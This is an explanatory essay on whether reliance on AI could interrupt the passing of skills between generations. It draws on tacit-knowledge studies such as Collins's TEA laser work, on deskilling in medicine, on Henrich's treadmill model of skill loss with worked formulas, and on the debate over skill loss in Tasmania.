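# Passing on human skills when machines hold more of the expertise

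## What has to happen for a skill to pass from one generation to the next?

Surgeons, toolmakers and pilots acquire much of their ability as beginners by watching, helping and practising beside people who are already good at the work. AI systems now do some of the work that beginners used to learn on, and researchers in several fields have begun to ask whether heavy reliance on these systems could interrupt the transmission of skills from one generation to the next. The answer depends on how transmission works, which anthropologists, philosophers and sociologists were studying long before AI was involved.

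Social learning means learning from others, by watching them, copying them or being taught by them, rather than alone. Many animals do this. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat then improves on the habit. Humans do improve on the skills they learn. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) describes this as a cycle in which someone changes a practice, others learn the change, performance gets better, and the process repeats. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn only one way. Skills that build up like this are called cumulative culture. The usual test for it comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution. They define it as behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". They give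 the example that people with the same kind of brain can survive in the Kalahari desert and in the Arctic, but only if they have learned from people who already live there.

Some researchers doubt that cumulative culture explains as much of human life as this suggests, and put more weight on genes or individual intelligence. But *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups built more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated person managed in the same time. Participants worked on computers, some of them alongside software "learning bots". Individual reasoning still mattered a good deal for coming up with innovations.

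People can also hold a skill without knowing why it works. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. Small amounts of leftover cyanide do serious harm over the years, but nobody can taste them, so a clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong at the time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes this case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich as an example of a practice that communities have to keep up against the judgment of intelligent individuals.

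### Tacit and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded as text, rules, drawings or data, such as a manioc recipe or a surgical textbook. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words and that others learn mainly by working alongside them.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists know how to keep their balance, but most could not say how they do it, and some who cycle perfectly well have quite the wrong idea of it. Polanyi's explanation is that people doing something skilled attend to the whole performance and rely on the small acts that make it up without attending to them. Switching attention to the small acts spoils the performance, as happens when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the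 ball. To explain a skill, experts would therefore have to describe details they do not attend to while working.

Polanyi thought the same was true of judgement. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a book, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside by practising under a teacher.

Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully describe because pupils fill the gap that every instruction leaves. They do this by their own intelligent effort, and those who succeed discover something the teacher could not tell them. He also accepted that the line between tacit and codified knowledge can move. Studies of a skilled worker's movements can identify some of the acts involved, which helps in training, but a beginner who has mastered those acts separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

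### The TEA laser

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday examples. The best-known field evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. While looking for a master's thesis topic in 1970, he came across a research group trying to copy a new kind of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with him.

At the time, many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. But at higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas as an arc, and the laser needs an even discharge. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a solution, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. It used electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the line of the beam. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

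Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build a TEA laser spread between laboratories. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later interviewed members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The case suited his purpose because he could tell whether the knowledge had arrived by whether the laser worked.

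Nobody Collins spoke to had learned to build a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, using internal reports and unpublished drafts as well as journal articles, and by then about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded did so by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or through a transfer of staff. Of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period. Every laboratory that served as a source had built a working laser. Scientists twice told him they had tried to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

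Even a visit was often not enough, because the experts did not know which parts of their own practice mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance (a magnetic property) of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. The precision of the electrodes, by contrast, mattered less than the source laboratory implied. It supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

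Not all of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, though. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions while volunteering nothing. Collins separated these causes later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact:

- things the expert conceals, or has no room to print
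- things the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask about
- things that someone can point to or demonstrate but cannot convey in words or pictures
- things the expert does without realising that they matter
- things, such as forming a sentence in one's own language, that people do without knowing how.

Only the concealed kind would disappear if everybody were frank and journals had unlimited space. The transformer is one of the things experts don't realise matter. The electrodes seem to be a case of researchers in two laboratories worrying about different things.

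The same 2001 article describes a second, less competitive case. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time after being set ringing, but Western laboratories could not get close to its figures. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. It worked in the summer of 1999, after he had returned for another week. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill had now fully passed on, since the learner could do the work without the teacher.

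Evidence from two small groups of physicists cannot settle how most skills are passed on. Collins himself thought the laser was an unusually favourable case for his argument, because the field was new and the work was done by hand. He did not claim that building one from print was impossible, and by the time he wrote, an unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory had set out to follow it, but began by telephoning its authors. Collins also observes that some tacit know-how becomes explicit as the science improves, and some becomes unnecessary once somebody builds the procedure into a machine. Still, the laser case shows that a technique can have a large and growing literature while the ability to use it passes only between people in touch with one another.

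### Four conditions

This work as a whole suggests four conditions for a skill to reach the next generation. Enough people have to try to learn it, they need access to good practitioners, they have to practise the hard parts themselves, and learning has to be worthwhile for them.

The number of learners matters because copying is imperfect. In Henrich's treadmill model, copying errors erode a skill each generation, and only a large enough pool of learners makes up the loss. The groups Derex and Boyd studied also did best when they were large and partly connected, and when it was easy to learn from others. AI could shrink the pool by doing work that people would otherwise have entered a trade to do, or enlarge it by making the first steps easy enough for many more people to try.

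The laser study bears most directly on the need for access, which depends on the expert as much as on the learner. The British laboratory that was furthest ahead became harder to approach as it received more enquiries, and nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to give back. In most trades, beginners give back their labour, which is the bargain behind apprenticeship. AI could undercut that bargain by doing the beginner's chores, or it could widen access by bringing some expertise to people who would never meet an expert. Sahin points out in the essay *LLMs As Tools In The Continuum Of Human Cultural Evolution* that it is an open question whether learning from a language model counts as social learning.

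A learner closes Polanyi's gap by practising the hard parts. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of chest pain. In a study of more than 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had a cause outside the heart. The doctor has to keep several possibilities in mind and draw up a first list of likely diagnoses. If an AI system always writes that list, trainees practise comparing and supervising but don't learn to produce one themselves. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds that the danger may be greatest in ambiguous cases, because the system helps most with those. AI could reduce this practice by taking over the difficult steps, but it could also add to it by supplying more cases with instant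 feedback, a benefit that Nan Liu of the Duke-NUS Medical School described to the medical publisher JMIR.

Some models that Mesoudi and Thornton review imply that learning takes more time and effort as a culture accumulates knowledge, because there is more to learn. Learners can also decide that a skill is not worth the effort. One British laboratory in Collins's study gave up on building a TEA laser and bought one. AI could reduce the reward for learning by making the finished work cheap to buy, or it could make instruction quicker and cheaper.

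### Deskilling, never-skilling and deciding to stop

When people can no longer do something that a machine now does, one of three things may have happened. Deskilling occurs when a person's existing skill declines, usually through lack of practice. Never-skilling occurs when a beginner doesn't acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Or a profession may have deliberately dropped the skill.

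The vocabulary is most settled in medicine. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a 2025 Lancet article by Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol among others, uses both terms in this way. It also adds "mis-skilling", which is learning a faulty version of a skill and taking it for the real one. The literature review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses another name, "upskilling inhibition", for lost chances to learn.

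Never-skilling is the more serious of the two failures for passing on a skill. A surgeon who has gone rusty may still be able to recognise good work and regain some ability with practice. Someone who never learned has no skill to regain and, if Collins's go-betweens are any guide, cannot pass it on either.

Dropping a skill on purpose can be sensible. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss how education chose which skills to keep when calculators came into schools, though they see reasons the comparison with AI may not hold. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, accept that people may not need to develop or maintain their own skill at a task if AI becomes near perfect at it in nearly all circumstances.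 They expect medicine to be an exception, because new diseases and unusual injuries keep turning up. Dropping a skill is a decision only if somebody has weighed the loss and planned for what happens when the machine fails. The manioc example shows how this can go wrong, because people can weigh only the benefits they know a practice has.

While the machine is running, output figures hardly distinguish the three. In a made-up example, a machine finds a share *m* of the tumours on a set of scans, and a radiologist working alone would find a share *h* of them. If the two miss tumours independently and the radiologist never overrules a correct finding, together they find a share of 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*). With *m* at 95%, four departments would report the following.

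| Department | Found without the machine | Found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists have kept their skill | 90% | 99.5% |
| Experienced radiologists have lost practice (deskilling) | 75% | 98.75% |
| Trainees never learned to read scans alone (never-skilling) | 60% | 98% |
| The department chose to stop teaching the skill | 60% | 98% |

Human ability differs by thirty points across the departments, but their results with the machine differ by only one and a half. Radiologists can add only what the machine misses, so differences in skill can't change the total by more than five points, and that margin shrinks as the machine improves. If the radiologists accept whatever the machine finds, all four departments report exactly 95%. A department that found 90% before it had the machine would see its results improve in every row of the table, including the rows in which the skill has gone.

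People who work with a machine may not notice that they have lost a skill or never learned it. Macnamara and colleagues point out that someone who gives up a task altogether knows that they are out of practice, whereas a surgeon with an AI assistant goes on operating successfully and has little reason to wonder how the operation would have gone without it. Learners can likewise mistake the quality of the joint result for the quality of their own work. Someone has to measure their performance without the machine to find out, and even that shows only that the skill is missing, not why. Distinguishing deskilling from never-skilling requires a record of what the same people could do before. Distinguishing either from a deliberate choice to give up the skill requires finding out whether anyone made that choice.

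## How can a population lose a skill that nobody decided to give up?

A skill can disappear even when everyone values it, plenty of beginners try to learn it, and all of them copy the best practitioner they have. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) sets out a short mathematical model of how this happens. It was meant to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians seem to have lost tools and techniques after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though other researchers dispute that reading of the evidence. The argument applies to any skill that people learn by copying. The name "treadmill model" fits because learners have to improve on what they copy just to keep the skill at the same level. It comes from a phrase that Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, trace to a 2010 paper by Kline and Boyd.

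### The treadmill model step by step

Suppose a single number measures each person's skill, such as how straight an arrow-maker's shafts are. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the best practitioner of the previous one. Most fall short, and the typical shortfall is α (alpha). Their results also vary because of luck, mistakes and experiments, and β (beta) measures the spread. A few learners end up better than the person they copied. A skill that is hard to imitate has a large α. If people also make very different guesses about how to do it, β is large too.

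Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, which statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. Its peak lies α below the best practitioner's skill. The derivation needs two facts about this curve:

- the average result lies 0.577β above the peak
- the best of *N* results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm.

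The best practitioner is therefore better than the average one by β ln *N*. If average skill is now *z*, the best practitioner's skill is *z* + β ln *N*. The next generation copies that person, so its results peak at *z* + β ln *N* − α, and its average is 0.577β higher than that. Subtracting *z* leaves the change in one generation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Imperfect copying pulls average skill down by α. Having many varied learners, of whom the next generation copies only the best, pushes it up. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners, below which the skill declines:

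*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The critical number is about 616 when α is seven times β, and about 4,550 when α is nine times β. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates individual learners instead of solving the equation, gets similar figures of about 639 and 4,806.

The critical number climbs quickly because, as α grows relative to β, learners become much less likely to surpass the person they copied. The chance is about one in 1,100 when α is seven times β, and about one in 8,100 when it is nine times β. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, for both skills.

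| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 2,500 | +1.40 | −0.60 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |

Halving the number of learners always costs 0.69β a generation, because ln 2 is 0.69. Going from 5,000 learners to 2,500 costs as much as going from 1,000 to 500. What matters is how much margin the skill had. The easier skill could lose half its learners three times over, from 5,000 down to 625, and still not decline, whereas the harder one starts to decline the first time. (Henrich's own illustration is a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. He describes the harder skill as still improving slowly at 4,000, but by his formula it would already be just below the threshold.)

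The decline can also be slow. With 2,500 learners, the harder skill would take about fifteen generations to fall by the gap between a master and a typical pupil. Each generation would still be learning from the best people it had, and might not notice anything wrong.

The formula gives the direction of change but not where the change stops. In the tutorial *Model 9*, Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, points out that skill in this model rises or falls forever, though a real skill cannot fall below zero.

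*N* is the effective population, the people who are learning the skill and can learn it from one another. Henrich started with an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians and got 800 to 1,000 learners after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not do the task. Contact with neighbouring groups can make *N* larger than the group itself.

### What AI could change

AI could affect all three terms. If fewer people enter a trade, *N* falls, and if beginners get less practice at the hard parts, α rises. If beginners all get help from the same few systems, their attempts may be more alike, with fewer lucky successes as well as fewer failures, so β falls. But a good AI teaching tool that explained the work, corrected mistakes and supplied more practice would lower α.

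As an illustration, take the easier skill with 1,000 learners, which is improving slowly.

| What changes | Change per generation (in units of the original β) | Critical number of learners |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.48 | 616 |
| Half as many learners | −0.21 | 616 |
| Learners fall 10% further short (α up 10%) | −0.22 | 1,240 |
| Attempts vary 10% less (β down 10%) | −0.26 | 1,340 |
| Half as many learners, but a teaching tool cuts α by 10% | +0.49 | 306 |

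A 10% change in how well people learn has about the same effect as halving the number of learners, *N*, because *N* enters the formula only through its logarithm. If that holds for real trades, AI's effect on the training of the remaining beginners could matter more than their number.

However, all of this is an analogy until someone measures the terms. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β for different tools. Without such estimates for radiology or carpentry, we can't tell how close either field is to its threshold. It's also unclear how much AI use raises α over a career. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a model in which a population can settle into either high skill with little AI use or low skill with a lot of it. According to the paper, existing findings do not establish whether the short-term effects of AI assistance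 turn into lasting losses.

### A model in which AI narrows variation

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, for example by asking for suggestions and then writing an essay themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and have it write the essay. They assume that both uses lower α, which brings AI users closer to the best practitioner on average, and β, which makes their results more alike. They also assume that substitution lowers both more than complementary use does.

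In the main comparison, complement use cut α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution cut both by half. A tenth of each simulated population adopted AI at the start, and people tended to copy the habits of anyone more skilled. The substitution population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

When the two habits competed within a single population, though, substitution won. Everyone was copying the same master, and those who substituted came closer to matching the master on average, so others took up their habit. Complement use could win only if the population was divided into groups that rarely picked up habits from one another. In one set of runs, the probability of learning from one's own group had to be above about 0.9.

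Zhong and colleagues call the danger "cultural collapse", but in these runs skill doesn't collapse. Their starting values (α = 1, β = 0.5 and 1,000 learners) describe a skill that about five people could keep going. Put into Henrich's formula, they give the following growth in average skill per generation once everyone has the same habit:

- 2.74 without AI
- 2.76 with complement use
- 1.37 with substitution.

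Substitution halves the rate of improvement. It doesn't raise the critical number of learners, because α and β shrink in the same proportion.

The result depends heavily on how much AI narrows variation. Zhong and colleagues show that AI slows progress only when the percentage cut in β, divided by the percentage cut in α, is greater than α/[β(0.577 + ln *N*)]. With their starting values, this threshold is 0.27. An AI system that halved α would therefore slow progress only if it also cut β by more than about 13%. If it cut β by 5%, substitution would be the better habit in the long run as well.

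For harder skills, AI would have to reduce variation even more before it did any harm. For a skill with α at seven times β and 1,000 learners, the figure is 0.94, so AI would have to reduce variation almost as much as it reduced error. If a skill were already declining, a tool that halved both error and variation would slow the decline. Zhong and colleagues likewise find that the advantage of complement use shrinks as skills get harder. Their model is therefore better read as a warning about slower progress in fields that depend on variety, such as music, than about the loss of difficult skills.

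Some evidence supports the narrowing assumption. Zhong and colleagues cite one-off experiments and studies of existing texts, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how AI changes social learning over time. They also say they picked starting values that would make the system sensitive to AI.

I think the model's assumption about α matters more for transmission. Each simulated person has one skill score, which includes whatever the AI contributed, and the next generation copies from that score. A beginner who could do nothing without the AI may count as highly skilled, so never-skilling doesn't appear in the model. If AI improves assisted work but worsens unassisted performance, the true α is rising while the model has it falling.

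### Knowledge that takes longer to learn

Henrich keeps α the same however much a population knows. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argued that α should grow as knowledge accumulates, because each generation has more to learn. British students learn mathematics in roughly the order people invented it, and even at master's level they learn nothing discovered after about 1900. Mesoudi also cites Jones's analysis of 294 scientists and inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, which Jones attributed to longer training.

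Mesoudi's change to the model is to multiply α by the average skill *z* that the population has already reached. Skill then stops rising at

*z* = β(0.577 + ln *N*)/α

With his example values (100 learners, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05), the ceiling is about 1.3. Doubling the number of learners raises it only to about 1.5, whereas halving α doubles it to 2.6. The change also means that when learners are lost, skill settles at a lower level instead of falling for ever, because there is less to copy.

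A second version gives each person a fixed amount of effort over a lifetime. They first copy what others know, then use what is left to invent something new. Progress stops once copying takes up all the effort, and at that point extra people don't help. When learners could pick out the best version of each technique, increasing the population beyond about 100 made little difference. Reducing the effort needed to learn did help. Mesoudi gives the printing press and the internet as examples, and an AI tutor that really sped up learning would have the same effect.

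### Do the assumptions hold?

In Henrich's model, every learner knows who the best practitioner is and can reach that person. He calls this assumption conservative because it makes a skill easier to keep. If skill declines even then, it should decline faster when people choose their teachers badly. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepts that reasoning for losses of skill but not for gains. In his simulations of a related model, population size made almost no difference when learners copied people at random, and none when they copied whatever was typical. When he replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution, Henrich's result still held, but it took a larger fall in population to produce the same loss.

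A larger population does not always help, according to an experiment by Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. Populations of different sizes built paper planes over several generations, and the smaller populations improved the most.

Having more learners protects a skill only if they can tell who is good at it and get access to those people. AI might make skilled people harder to identify. If work done with a machine looks much the same whoever did it, beginners will struggle to tell which of their seniors could do it without the machine.

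Many people learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. Henrich calculated that this slows both the gain and the loss of skill but doesn't change the critical population size. This is only partly reassuring, because his equation implies that children match their parents' skill on average, with no loss in copying.

Treating skill as one number is also a simplification, because many skills have parts that depend on one another, so changing one step can spoil several others. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, simulated such skills in populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. For simple skills, the larger population did better. As the parts became more interdependent, it still produced the best individuals, but it no longer reliably accumulated more skill. Good practitioners stood out less from the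 rest, and small copying errors did more damage.

Andersson and Read raise a different objection. They think Henrich's verbal account confuses how well people perform a skill (*z* in his formula) with how hard it is to learn (α), and that Mesoudi does the same. The distinction affects the prediction because if people who lose some of their ability switch to a cruder version of the tool, which is easier to copy, α falls too and the decline may stop. Andersson and Read conclude that population size can't be the main explanation for a culture's complexity, though it may be one cause among several.

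Nobody in Henrich's model writes anything down, so each generation can learn only from the previous generation's practitioners. Andersson and Törnberg's *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* calculates the chance of copying all *a* parts of a skill correctly as *q*^*a*, where *q* is the chance of copying one part correctly. If *q* is 99%, a learner gets a 100-part skill entirely right about 37% of the time. If *q* rises to 99.9%, that becomes about 90%. Andersson and Törnberg list teaching, institutions and stored information among the things that can raise accuracy. When they combined accuracy with population size in one model, size mattered for small groups but not for larger ones.

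An experiment on language models suggests how well a complete record can prevent loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. After twelve generations, 20% of the rarer words in the original training text remained. When a tenth of each new training text came directly from the book, 49% remained, and when every earlier text stayed in the training data, all of them did. Le identifies this loss with Henrich's mechanism, but the words disappeared by chance during sampling, which Henrich treats as a separate process.

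Words are also much easier to store than skills, as the laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from articles found.

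## Did small and isolated populations really lose skills this way?

The best-known case is Tasmania, which the treadmill model was built to explain. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land now under the Bass Strait. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off, and they seem to have had no contact with the mainland until European explorers arrived. Tasmania therefore looks like a natural experiment in what happens when the number of people who can learn from one another suddenly falls, but researchers disagree about almost every part of the result.

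### The Tasmanian record

Henrich estimates that the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items at the time of European contact. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. People kept warm by slinging wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbing grease or ochre on their bare skin. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. They also wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

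The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills comes from excavations, since the gap alone could have arisen from mainlanders inventing some of these things after the sea rose. Bone tools turn up in Tasmanian sites going back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared, and no European observer mentions one. Henrich suspects that people had used some of them to make warm clothing, which would link the loss of the tools to the loss of the clothing.

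The loss of fishing is more doubtful. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish probably supplied about a fifth of the meat that Tasmanians ate, second only to seals. Fish bones then become rarer, and after about 3,800 years ago there are none anywhere on the island. Tasmanians refused the fish that Europeans offered them and were disgusted by the idea of eating it. But Bassett, a sceptic, has argued that the old fish bones came from the guts of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones keep appearing long after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

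Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly smaller and finer. The treadmill model predicts this mixture, since losing learners pushes only the harder skills below their thresholds. Henrich's example of a hard skill is making bone-tipped arrows in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which took fourteen steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. Small mistakes greatly affected how well the arrow worked.

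### Did Tasmanians lose skills or stop needing them?

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their work. On this view, people give up a skill when it is no longer worth the time it takes to learn, for instance because they have changed how they get food. The Tasmanian losses would then be more like a profession dropping a skill than a failure to pass skills on.

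Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that learners could not have made that calculation. Someone who has never seen a boomerang doesn't know how long it takes to learn to throw one. If each generation had tried making bone tools and given up, later sites should contain many unfinished or badly made ones, but they don't.

Henrich also checked whether climate could explain such simple equipment. He counted the parts of the most complicated tool in each of four classes of food-getting equipment and added up the counts. Across a sample of foraging societies, temperature accounted for half of the variation in this score, with more complicated tools in colder places. Three island peoples scored well below the level expected for their climate.

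| Society | Score | Score predicted from temperature | Contact with other societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 7 | 27.4 | None for about 10,000 years |
| Tiwi, northern Australia | 6 | 14.6 | Very little |
| Yahgan, Tierra del Fuego | 23 | 35 | Tenuous |

The people of Groote Eylandt, another island off northern Australia, have the same climate as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, and they scored only slightly below their predicted level. The Andaman Islanders, 80 miles off the coast of Asia, scored well above theirs, which fits the theory only if they had outside contact. Henrich's evidence for that contact was a few mentions by early Chinese, Japanese and Arab writers, which he admitted was "not much to go on".

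Read and Henrich disagreed partly over the temperature figure for Tasmania. Read had raised it, and no other society's, which made Tasmania's simple tools look less odd. Henrich pointed out that the new figure would put Tasmania in the tropics. But Henrich judged how isolated each society was after seeing its tool score, and a score from one moment can't show whether people lost tools or never had them.

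Ten years later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) re-examined the excavated evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that the bone point is the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians who no longer did this still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and seaworthy canoes, mined ochre and passed on a rich store of songs, dances and stories. The canoes are also in dispute, since Henrich calls them crude rafts. If a shortage of learners destroys the hardest skills first, bone points should have been among the last to disappear.

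Andersson and Read offer a simpler explanation. They say that, with one exception, the points come from extremely cold periods, when people needed them to make clothes, and that this need shrank when the Ice Age ended. They also find no evidence that the points got worse after the sea rose, whereas Henrich reports a gradual decline in quality. This disagreement matters more than most because the treadmill model predicts slow deterioration, while a tool that people stopped needing could disappear without getting worse first.

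Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered Vaesen's group in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania to a separate paper because a reply on that case would have needed a detailed review of the evidence, and added that little in the theory depended on it. But they warned against judging bone points apart from the equipment they belonged to. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows stop working rather than working 10% less well, and knowing how to shape a bow or feather an arrow becomes useless.

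Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the treadmill. Its people certainly lost one simple tool, but a change in climate might explain why, and they may never have had the more striking items on the list.

### Is the model's picture of learning realistic?

The 2016 exchange was also about whom people learn from. The treadmill model works only if at least some learners seek out the best practitioner. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which people in small societies learned mostly from their parents. If everyone learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference.

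Henrich and colleagues read the same studies differently. They think children learn the basics from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. When asked where they learned a skill, people tend to name a parent, which hides the later learning. The Aka, who live in the Congo Basin, reported learning most skills from their parents, yet their young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from prestigious shamans. Henrich and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here, since their model needs only some copying of more skilled people.

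Vaesen and colleagues also raise a more serious objection. Practice improves skill, so a community that has lost its best practitioners can make up for it by spending more time on learning, but the model doesn't account for this.

Read also thought the model needed implausibly large copying errors. Henrich replied with the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 in a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. In this example, α is six times β. By his formula, the best of the 1,000 would score about 180 and beat the grandmaster. The best in a class of ten would score only about 88, and would then have to train the next class.

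Henrich and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Bell estimated the model's two terms, α and β, for women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's results followed the lopsided curve that the model assumes, and the estimates suggested that skill could well decline if the teachers weren't good enough. The technique had in fact died out on Tonga after European contact. But the study covers only one craft, and we can't infer the values for radiology from it.

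Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, object that a small society is not short of talent, because even 500 people will include about ten in the top 2% for skill. But those ten are only the best of their own generation. Whether any of them can match the previous master depends on how hard the skill is to copy. In the treadmill model, fewer than one learner in a thousand matches the master at the harder skills.

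### Comparisons between societies

If population size matters in general, larger societies should tend to have more complicated tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this on the tools Pacific islanders used to fish and gather seafood around the time of early European contact. They chose islands partly because earlier tests used mainland societies and lacked data on how much contact each had with its neighbours.

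The study covered ten island groups and, according to a column by the science writer Matt Ridley, scored each tool by counting its working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

Read rejected this result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). As Andersson and Read summarise the case, Hawaii was an outlier, with 275,000 people. It also farmed fish on a large scale, although the study was supposed to cover only subsistence fishing. The weak evidence that contact with other islands made tools more complicated disappears without Hawaii, or once the analysis accounts for the danger from ocean currents on each fishing trip. These two points undermine the evidence about contact more than the evidence about population size.

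Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only the Pacific study and one other supported population size. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. In most of the remaining six, environmental risk mattered instead.

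Henrich and colleagues argue that the theory concerns the number of people who can learn from one another, whereas the negative studies used headcounts of groups that traded and mixed with their neighbours. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in North America as separate cultures, although the Shoshone intermarried and held rituals together every year. The headcounts were also unreliable. Of 15 groups that also appear in an older review of the census evidence, the main source matched the review for only one. It listed 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, compared with 3,900 in the review.

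The complaint is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test, because few studies have measured who could learn from whom. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend their time on one craft, and Vaesen and colleagues note that neither study supporting the theory allowed for this. Comparing societies at one moment also can't show any of them losing a skill. Henrich and colleagues cite some evidence of loss from language, a study of basic vocabulary in Polynesia which found that smaller populations lost words faster than larger ones.

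Evidence from the Arctic supports both sides. About 400 Inuit in eastern Greenland, isolated enough from their southern neighbours to stay genetically distinct, made a harpoon with 36 parts, far more complicated than anything from Tasmania, where the population was about ten times as large. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now accepts that the environment, rather than his treadmill model, explains how complicated Inuit tools are. A small population can evidently keep a very hard skill if its members depend on it.

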